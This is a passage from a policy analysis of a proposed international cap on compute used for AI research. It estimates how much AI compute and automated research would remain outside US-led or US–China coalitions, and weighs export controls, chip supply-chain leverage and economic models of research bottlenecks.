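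The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so US export law already permits one use of a chip while restricting another. This is an encouraging precedent for a cap on AI research, although research would be harder to tell apart from other work than shopping recommendations are.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. When senators introduced a bill on remote access in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said in a statement that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for such access. The House passed its version, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the transfer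 of chips to a data centre rather than the rental. A court might accept that, but a company that sued could quote the senators. Passing the bill would remove most of the doubt, although IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a much more ambitious scheme that came close to taking effect in 2025, would have required licences to export AI chips to most of the world. According to Lennart Heim of RAND in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the United States and 18 allies could have bought freely. Most other countries could have easily got approval for orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents, and could have got larger orders approved up to a national limit of roughly 50,000. Companies that wanted more would have had to secure their sites, account for their chips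 twice a year and admit US inspectors.

An inference cap could use the same mechanisms and add a limit on research to the conditions. But the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, warned in the same discussion that the bureau's enforcement capacity was "quite limited" and that it didn't know where all the chips were.

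### The outside share today

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, China about 10% and everyone else 18%. A cap covering only the United States would therefore leave 28% outside, and one covering the United States and China would leave 18%. Calculating the outside share for the other two coalitions requires splitting up that 18%, which no public source does completely.

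Europe has 4 or 5 percent of the world's AI compute. A convenient list of US allies is the "G7+" group in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which consists of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The group's data centres outside the United States and Europe are mostly ordinary cloud sites that nobody has counted.

The non-European allies' share is easier to estimate by subtracting what other countries have. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, 2% of the world's total, and much of that is in Southeast Asia. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding around 3 GW of data-centre capacity over a few years, a lot of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If AI chips used a third of that capacity, at 1 kW each including their servers and cooling, Malaysia alone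 would have a million H100-equivalents. The Gulf has perhaps another 1% of the world's total. The Gulf and Southeast Asia together therefore probably have 3 to 7% of the total, and India, Brazil and all remaining countries 1 to 3%. This leaves very roughly 4 to 9% for the non-European allies.

| Coalition | Outside share by territory | Range | If the cap also binds members' companies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
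| United States alone | 28% | 28–30% | about 21% |
| United States, Europe and Asian and other allies | 17% | 14–23% | about 14% |
| The same with the Gulf and Southeast Asia | 12% | 11–16% | about 11% |
| United States and China | 18% | 17–18% | about 10% |

The top of each range, except in the last row, assumes that the customs method missed all the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have brought into China, which would make China's share 13%. The last column uses the rough estimate that American hyperscalers have 7% of the world's AI compute outside the US, and assumes that half of this is in Europe and the other allied countries. For the coalition with China, it also subtracts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, some of which the hyperscalers own.

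China's share may also be lower than 10%. A tenth of 50 million H100-equivalents would be 5 million, but researchers can account for only about 3 million in China, or 6%. The customs estimate covers everything since 2022, and China's share has probably fallen in the past few months, as the United States has taken most of the new chips. If 6% is right, the broadest coalition without China would leave about 8% outside.

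In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel still used the older cluster shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). On those figures, a US cap would leave 25% of AI compute outside, and a joint cap with China would leave 10%. China's participation makes a much larger difference on those figures than on the customs data, which are the better guide.

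The rest of the world holds more of the compute outside an American cap than China does, 18 percentage points against 10. But the politics favor adding China, because its share depends on one government. The other 18 points depend on dozens, and Europe, the largest block among them, would need many states to agree. The compute outside a joint US–Chinese cap would also be scattered, with no country holding even half as much as China does now.

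The United States could also reach much of the 18% without anyone's agreement, by bringing back a worldwide licence requirement for chip exports and making the cap a condition of each licence. The condition would apply only to chips exported afterwards, but if the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the start would make up 60% of it within a year and 84% within two. The outside share would then, in principle, approach China's own share, as it would with the broadest coalition. But Washington would be imposing on its allies a rule much like the one it has just repealed after protests from industry and those allies, and it would need far more inspectors than it has.

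### Who might join

No government has yet invited others to join an inference cap, so the best evidence of who would join is which groups countries have joined for other reasons. The most relevant group is Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its earlier members include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Ten more joined in June 2026, Tanner and colleagues report: the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan, and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). That made 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

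On paper, this comes close to the third coalition in the table. It includes most of Europe's compute through the EU, the main Asian allies, two Gulf states and Singapore. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were not among the ten that joined in June.

But the declaration is not binding, and it is meant to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth approach to AI". A government that signed it has shown it wants a good place in the American supply chain, which is weak evidence that it would accept American limits on research. The initiative's most useful contribution to a cap may be a platform the State Department plans to fund, which would track the origin of chips and AI hardware in transit, starting with Panama's ports. The platform is intended to speed up shipping, but a coalition could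 use the same records to trace where its chips went.

Most allies would give up little by joining. Few of them have companies that run AI research on a large scale, and a cap on research inference would not restrict the AI used in their chatbots, hospitals and factories. They are more likely to worry about depending on the United States. Rhodium Group describes a backlash among middle powers after an export-control order forced Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model for all users within days of its launch. After seeing this, governments may not want a rule that keeps their own developers small while the best models remain under American control. They could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to those models in return for joining.

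Phillips-Robins and colleagues' case for a coalition of democracies shows a different obstacle. They want the members to pool their land, power and capital to build AI data centres faster, and they argue that an AI race led by authoritarian governments would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. Someone who accepts that argument could support a cap on research that left construction alone, but only if it did not let China catch up.

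The Gulf states are probably easier to persuade than their independence in other matters suggests. The Emirates have already agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, and a limit on AI research would be a smaller sacrifice, since their plans depend mainly on serving customers. Southeast Asia is harder to persuade because some of its data-centre business comes from the Chinese companies that a cap would restrict. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licences. This may lead them to adopt the cap officially, with much less compliance in their data centres.

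The second coalition therefore looks achievable within a year or two of the United States binding its own companies, but unlikely before that. Of the countries in the third coalition, the Gulf states and Singapore would follow. India is in Pax Silica but wants its own AI industry, and could join or stay out. It has little compute today, so its decision would matter more in 2031 than now.

### Whether China might

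China says that countries should cooperate on AI through new international institutions and that AI should be widely available. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for innovation, and the action plan they released covers computing, open ecosystems and security governance. None of this commits China to limiting the compute it uses for AI research. Xi Jinping has also called for AI hardware and software that China completely controls, so China would not accept a cap run from Washington.

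Rhodium Group thinks a credible safety dialogue between the US and China is possible. It expects Chinese developers to have models as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within months, and thinks fear of such models is pushing both governments towards similar rules on releasing them. But release rules are much easier to agree on than a cap on research, because each government can observe what the other's companies release.

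If the cap limited research to 5% of each country's compute, the United States would keep its lead over China of about seven to one in research compute, and China would be agreeing to stay behind. If both countries accepted the same absolute limit, the lead would disappear, and it is hard to imagine Congress accepting that. An agreement would have to lie between the two, perhaps with a higher percentage for China. Neither government has published a proposal of this kind.

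Enforcement would also differ from every other case, because the United States can't attach new conditions to Huawei's chips or to smuggled ones, and it has no legal means of inspecting data centres in China. Only the Chinese government could apply the cap there, and the other members would need a way to check that it had.

### The outside share in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. These shares are measured by electrical power, which overstates China's compute. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% today by the same measure, so it forecasts a rise of 3.5 percentage points. Comparing the 15% with China's current 10% share of processing capacity would exaggerate the rise.

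Splitting the 11% again takes some guesswork. Six countries account for almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects: South Korea and Canada have 7.6 GW, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia 8.5 GW, and India and Brazil 7.5 GW. Dividing the 11% in the same proportions gives each pair between 3.5 and 4 percentage points.

The second column below corrects for efficiency. Chinese owners currently need about 2.3 times as much power as others for the same processing capacity. Dividing China's 15 points by 2.3 and recalculating the total reduces its share to about 7%.

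| Coalition | Outside share in 2031, by gigawatts | By processing capacity, if the efficiency gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 31% | 25% |
| United States, Europe and Asian and other allies | 22% | 15% |
| The same with the Gulf and Southeast Asia | 18% | 11% |
| United States and China | 16% | 17% |

The shares of processing capacity outside the cap hardly change between now and 2031, but the amounts grow substantially. Europe 2031 projects roughly 370 GW worldwide by then, so even the 18% in the third row would be 67 GW, more than twice the AI compute the whole world had at the start of 2026.

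The efficiency gap will probably widen. Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, and Huawei's planned buildings use more power per H100-equivalent than its current ones. If Chinese owners needed five times as much power as others for the same compute, China's share would be only about 3%, and the third coalition would leave about 7% outside.

The American share is the other big uncertainty. Digitimes' *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) predicts that the United States will have 118 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030 and keep a substantial lead over China. The Europe 2031 forecast implies about 200 GW for American AI compute alone that year. If the gap arises because Digitimes expects slower growth everywhere, the shares don't change. But if American grids limit capacity to 118 GW while the rest of the world builds as planned, the American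 share in 2030 would be only about 56%, and a cap adopted by the United States alone would leave 44% outside. Chips that American companies couldn't plug in at home would go to other countries, raising that figure further. Many of those chips would still belong to American companies, so it would matter much more than it does today whether the cap applied to compute on American territory or to compute owned by American companies.

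### Slowing growth outside the coalition

A coalition can also influence how much compute is outside it, because a few of its likely members control how AI chips are made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: packaging and the most advanced silicon wafers, both from TSMC in Taiwan, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese companies supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

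The coalition therefore needs Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, along with the United States. These four partners probably have only a few per cent of the world's AI compute, so including them barely changes the share outside the cap when it starts. But over the following years they matter more than any other members. All four have at least endorsed Pax Silica, and the Netherlands joined only in June 2026.

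Withholding finished chips takes effect within months. Withholding memory takes longer, because chip designers can stockpile it, as Huawei did. Withholding lithography machines takes years to have its full effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have, but it is the hardest restriction to get around. Europe 2031 assumes the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If none of them are in China, every chip that needs one will come from a factory outside China.

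A holdout that makes no AI chips of its own would soon have a negligible share of the world's AI compute if it were completely cut off from new chips. If it started with 2% and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would be 0.8% after one year and about 0.3% after two. It could still do as much AI research as before on the chips it already had. The threat of a cut-off should be enough to bring in the Gulf states, Malaysia or Brazil, if the coalition is willing to carry it out.

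China is different because it makes its own chips. If it starts from 3 million H100-equivalents and adds 1 to 1.5 million in 2027, it would have 4 to 4.5 million by the end of the year. The world's stock would be about 125 million by then, so China's share would be around 3.5%. This is far below what the 2031 forecast implies, even after the correction for efficiency. The forecast can be right only if Chinese chipmaking speeds up greatly, the controls loosen, or growth elsewhere slows sharply.

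However, the coalition has less left to threaten China with. The United States already withholds its best chips and the most advanced lithography machines from China, and restricts its access to foreign memory. The United States could press its partners to stop servicing the older machines in Chinese factories, or to close the remaining gaps in restrictions on memory and equipment sales. Beyond that, its main lever is an offer to relax the controls if China joins the cap. Such an offer would increase China's compute while limiting what China could do with it, so it is worthwhile only if the coalition can verify the limit.

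China could retaliate. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing is ready to use its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries, which could disrupt Western manufacturing of robots and other devices. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch AI traces chips through each country's whole economy, including cars and phones, so its estimate is better evidence of which country would suffer more in a trade war than of which would lose more AI compute.

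Some governments may not realise how much leverage they have. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents, most of them national, with countries' actual positions in the AI supply chain. They found that the documents tend to name finished products such as language models and omit materials, packaging and networking hardware. A country with an important packaging plant whose AI strategy focuses on chatbots might ask for little in return for joining a coalition, or leave one without realising what capacity the coalition would lose.

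## How much automated research the outside compute could support

The share of AI research done outside a cap can rise a long way while the share of AI compute outside it stays the same. Chips in both holdout and coalition countries can run AI researchers, chatbots or the recommendations on a video app. A cap doesn't move any of these chips, but it reduces the fraction of the coalition's chips used for research.

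### From a share of chips to a share of research

Let *O* be the compute outside the cap and *f* the fraction of it that goes to research. Let *I* be the compute inside and *g* the fraction that the cap allows for research. Then:

outside research share = (*O* × *f*) ÷ (*O* × *f* + *I* × *g*)

Suppose 10% of the world's compute is outside the cap and everyone uses 15% of their compute for research. Of every 100 units of compute, outsiders use 1.5 for research and the coalition uses 13.5, so outsiders do 10% of the research. If the coalition cuts its fraction from 15% to 1.5%, it uses 1.35 units for research while outsiders still use 1.5. The outsiders' share rises to 1.5/2.85, or about 53%.

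The outsiders in this example do no more research than before. Their share rises only because the coalition does less, and the world's research compute falls by 81%, from 15 units to 2.85. A cap can therefore be working even when the outside share is high, though the coalition then has little left to cut. If it stopped all its research, the world total would fall by only another 1.35 units.

Cutting research inside the coalition tenfold multiplies the ratio of outside to inside research by ten. The table applies this to the four coalitions, first assuming that outsiders use the same fraction of their compute for research as the coalition did before the cap, then assuming that they use a third of that fraction.

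| Coalition | Outside share of compute | Outside share of research after the cut, equal fractions | The same, if outsiders' fraction is a third as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 28% | 80% | 56% |
| United States, Europe and Asian and other allies | 17% | 67% | 41% |
| The same with the Gulf and Southeast Asia | 12% | 58% | 31% |
| United States and China | 18% | 69% | 42% |

Even the lower figure is probably too high for a coalition that includes China. The compute outside that coalition would be in Europe, the Gulf, Malaysia and dozens of other places with few companies doing frontier research, so its research fraction may be well under a third of the American one. China has several such companies, and its fraction could be close to the American one. Under the formula, China's membership therefore matters more than the shares of chips suggest.

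### What the leading developers use

The five largest users of research compute are American developers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each used at the end of 2025, including rented chips but excluding chips that Google and Meta use for other things.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | 5% of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 87,000 |
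| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 79,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 60,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 50,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 31,000 |
| Total | about 6.1 million | | about 306,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo about the company. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the frontier laboratory and everything else. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million.

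OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five companies did the same, they used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research. The AI Futures Project's proposal would leave 5% of their total compute for capabilities research, or 0.31 million H100-equivalents, a tenth as much. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the time, so it could match the five companies' capped research compute with about 15% of its stock.

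This calculation assumes that the cap covers all five companies and no others, that the companies comply, that an H100-equivalent is as useful for research in China as in America, and that China's chips are available for research. It also assumes that half of the companies' compute went to research, which is doubtful because Anthropic estimates that less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

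But the 15% does not depend on what share of their compute the companies previously spent on research. The limit is 5% of a company's total compute, so the allowance is 0.31 million whether that share was half or two-thirds. A higher share only means a larger cut. The result is much more sensitive to the limit itself.

| Limit on research, as a share of the companies' compute | Research compute left to the five | Share of a 2-million stock that would match it |
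|---|---|---|
| None (half goes to research) | 3.1 million | 153% |
| 15%, as in Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay | 0.92 million | 46% |
| 10%, counting the AI Futures Project's allowance for spillover from safety work | 0.61 million | 31% |
| 5% | 0.31 million | 15% |

Without a cap, China could not match the five American companies' research even if it used every chip it had. Under a 15% cap, matching them would take almost half of its compute. Under a 5% cap, it might match them without changing how it uses its compute. No one has published the share of its compute that China uses for research, but the five companies used about 15% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents for research, and China may well use a similar share of its own.

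Adding up the five companies' compute also overstates the coalition's research capacity, because the companies compete, keep their methods secret and presumably run many of the same experiments. Under a 5% limit, OpenAI alone would have 87,000 H100-equivalents for research. That is less than the 103,000 it had in total at the end of 2023, and slightly more than Huawei's data centre at Horinger contains. A Chinese project could match OpenAI's 87,000 with 4–5% of China's AI compute. Without a cap, OpenAI would have about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, and the Chinese project would need 44% of China's compute to match that.

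These figures are all a year old, and the American companies' compute has grown faster than China's since. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's expense for the first half of 2026, which was 3.8 times the figure a year earlier. Some of that increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of a chip had risen by about 30% by May. If the five companies tripled their compute in 2026, they now have about 18 million H100-equivalents, and a 5% limit would leave them 0.92 million. To match that, China would need about 31% of its present 3 million, or 23% of the 4 million it has if we include what its companies rent abroad.

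As long as the coalition's compute grows faster than a holdout's, a percentage limit becomes harder for the holdout to match each year, but the coalition's own research grows too.

The allowance also depends on how the rule defines a company's compute. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips used for this would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. If OpenAI could count those chips, which all serve customers, its research allowance would rise from 87,000 to about 109,000 H100-equivalents.

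### How many researchers a chip can run

Equal research compute does not mean equal research. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run depends on its software as well as its chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K* ÷ *c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K* the compute for running AI researchers, *A* the quality of the laboratory's algorithms and *c* the compute that one AI researcher would need if *A* were 1. A holdout with a third of the coalition's inference compute and algorithms half as good could run a sixth as many AI researchers.

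A cap removes a smaller share of research labour while humans still do much of the work. If a laboratory has 2,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 18,000, cutting the AI labour tenfold leaves the equivalent of 3,800 researchers. That is 19% of the original labour, compared with 10% if AI did all the work. If the AI systems did the work of only 2,000 people, the same cut would leave 55%. For the same reason, a holdout with few chips but many good engineers is at less of a disadvantage today than it will be once AI does most of the research.

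How good each automated researcher is may matter more than how many there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses about human staff are weak evidence about AI, but if the answer is roughly right, a laboratory with better models could progress faster than one with many more chips. A holdout that had to rely on its own models would then fall behind by more than the chip counts suggest. If it could obtain the coalition's models, most of this disadvantage would disappear.

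The type of chip affects what research a holdout can do, because experiments that train models depend more on arithmetic speed than running AI researchers does. A country with a stock of Nvidia's H20s, which have fast memory and slow arithmetic, could run plenty of AI researchers but would have trouble testing their ideas. Huawei's 950PR has slower memory, so it is better suited to testing ideas than to running AI researchers.

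### Diminishing returns to compute

A laboratory with a tenth of the research compute usually makes progress at more than a tenth of the speed. This is because ten teams working at once get in each other's way and try some of the same things, and because a laboratory that has to drop nine experiments out of ten will drop the least promising. Economists often model the speed of progress as proportional to research input raised to a power, λ (lambda). If λ were 1, ten times the input would give ten times the speed.

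| λ | Speed with a tenth of the input | Input needed for half the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 37% |

Nobody has measured λ well for AI research, and these three values are only illustrations. The effect of a tenfold cut depends heavily on λ. The cut slows the coalition's research to a fifth of its former speed if λ is 0.7, but only to half if λ is 0.3.

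Strong diminishing returns, meaning a low λ, reduce the holdouts' disadvantage before the cap. In the example with 10% of compute outside, the holdouts then had a ninth of the coalition's research compute. They progressed at 21% of the coalition's speed if λ = 0.7 and at 52% if λ = 0.3. After the cap, their share of research compute jumps from 10% to 53%, and they go slightly faster than the coalition in both cases. With a low λ, the cap therefore changes their relative positions less than the jump in compute share suggests.

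The exponent describes how fast a laboratory improves its software, but it leaves out the compute needed to train models with that software. A better training method helps only when someone uses it in a training run, and a laboratory with a tenth of the chips has to make that run smaller or wait longer for it. Total progress therefore slows by more than the table shows, both for a company under the cap and for a holdout that is short of chips.

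A different model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), ties progress to the growth rate of compute rather than its amount. In this model, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper tests part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models. Within each family, models trained with more compute could do longer tasks, and the relationship was about the same in both families although their algorithms differ.

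Without outside help, China's chip production would increase its compute stock by 33–50% in a year, while the world's grows about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the relevant one here, China's growth rate is 31–44% of the world's. If the model is right, China's time horizons would lengthen at that same fraction of the world's pace. However, the test with Llama and Qwen supports only the link between an AI model's training compute and its capabilities. The forecast also assumes that better algorithms require growing compute, which the test doesn't establish.

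### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A laboratory short of chips could try to get more out of each experiment by having its AI researchers think harder about which ideas to test, design smaller trials and stop hopeless ones early. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

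Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. For 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, research compute and chip rental prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying disproportionately more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes.

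By this method σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute would replace each other easily.

But cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make experiments cheaper. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, experiments get more expensive as the best model grows. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

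These data can't resolve the contradiction. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the ratio is too uncertain to rely on.

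The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second estimate most. It implies that the number of frontier experiments a company has the compute to run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect is being estimated. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but this is not reassuring, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

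The first estimate also has problems. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, with a standard error too large to rule out 1, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the second result as qualitatively unchanged, but a value below 1 implies that compute and researchers are complements rather than substitutes. The headcounts also include sales and product staff, whose numbers probably grew faster than the number of researchers after ChatGPT's release.

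For a holdout with few chips, the two estimates have very different implications. Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress is

growth in *A* per year = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *F* combines research compute and labour, θ (theta) is a constant and φ (phi) describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

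If σ is above 1, the self-improvement loop can accelerate progress without new hardware as long as φ + λ is also above 1. Erdil and colleagues earlier found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1, but the evidence was mixed. Under these conditions, a holdout would start with fewer AI researchers than a large American company and take longer, but its shortage of chips would not stop the process.

If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if φ itself is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion. With σ below 1, a holdout would soon have more ideas than it could test, and its progress would depend on how many chips it could make, buy or smuggle.

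The effect of a strict inference cap inside the coalition depends on the same numbers. With σ at 2.58, a company could move the chips freed by the cap into experiments and lose little. With σ near zero, extra experiments would be worthless without researchers to design and interpret them, so the company would be limited by its human staff. A high σ would therefore let a holdout do a lot with few chips, and would also make a cap on inference alone least effective at slowing the companies under it.

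### The case that compute runs short late

Forethought's note addresses Epoch AI's argument that limited compute would stop any software-driven acceleration early. One study estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch wrote that if AI research were similar, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson restates this as a speed limit. The standard formula for combining two complementary inputs has a parameter ρ (rho), equal to (σ − 1)/σ. When ρ is negative, output approaches a ceiling as labour increases without limit and compute stays fixed. The middle column below gives that ceiling as a multiple of the starting speed, assuming labour and compute have equal weight. In this formula the ceiling is proportional to compute, so the values in the last column, for a project with a tenth of the chips,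 are a tenth of those in the middle column.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute | Maximum speed with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 (Epoch's example) | 6 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 102 |

If ρ is −0.4, a holdout with a tenth of the leader's research compute could never do research as fast as the leader does today, no matter how many highly capable AI researchers it had. If ρ is −0.2, it could reach up to three times the leader's current speed. Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the result depends heavily on which value is used.

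Davidson thinks the value for AI research most likely falls between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons. Most economic estimates cover a year or so, and estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input. AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also rely on changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. And they measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones.

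Another reason is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

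This is a good reply to the extreme view that σ is zero. It is a weaker reply to the view that the bottleneck is moderate, because companies hired many more researchers and bought much more compute during those ten years, and algorithms might have improved even faster if large experiments had not become so scarce.

The argument from maximum speed is weaker. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, so the preferred range for ρ mostly restates an intuition about the ceiling. According to the note itself, a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

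Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year. Forethought's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they fit in more than ten. These estimates are judgements, but they come from people who take the objection seriously and still expect a substantial acceleration.

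On this view, a holdout's shortage of chips would not protect anyone in the early stages. The forecasts for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 hardly differ until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. A holdout would reach the stages where AI first outperforms human researchers well before experiments became its main constraint. It would still be slower than a rival with more chips, because its AI researchers need chips too, but the delay might be months, whereas the manufacturing figures suggest it would never reach those stages.

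### Limits to working in parallel

A third argument concerns how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. In standard growth models, which use a fixed exponent λ, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test each improvement before they can start on the next.

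The alternative model adds an input called "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Research effort is then either the researchers and compute available or the amount that current tools can put to use, whichever is smaller. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example of such a tool. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs. The amount that can be put to use may therefore jump when AI takes over research, but it would still be limited.

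The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecasts stand. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but later. If it rises more slowly than the frontier, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't know which case applies and says researchers have barely studied the question.

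A low ceiling on how much compute one project can use well would help small projects relative to large ones. Suppose current tools let a single project make good use of at most 300,000 H100-equivalents of research compute. OpenAI's estimated 870,000 would then be no better than 300,000, and a Chinese project with 15% of the country's 2025 stock would have as much useful compute as OpenAI had without a cap. The 5% limit would cut OpenAI's useful compute from 300,000 to 87,000, a factor of about 3.4 instead of ten. The cap would therefore slow the coalition less than its designers intended, and the holdout would start less far behind.

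But the holdout would need equally good tools, and its hardware would limit how fast it could work. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and connecting thousands of them makes up for only part of the difference. A Chinese laboratory with as many H100-equivalents as an American one may therefore wait longer for each result.

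Adding more automated researchers also helps little if they all think alike. Copies of one model share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Five competing American companies with different models may explore more ideas than one national project of the same total size, which is an argument for counting their compute as one total after all.

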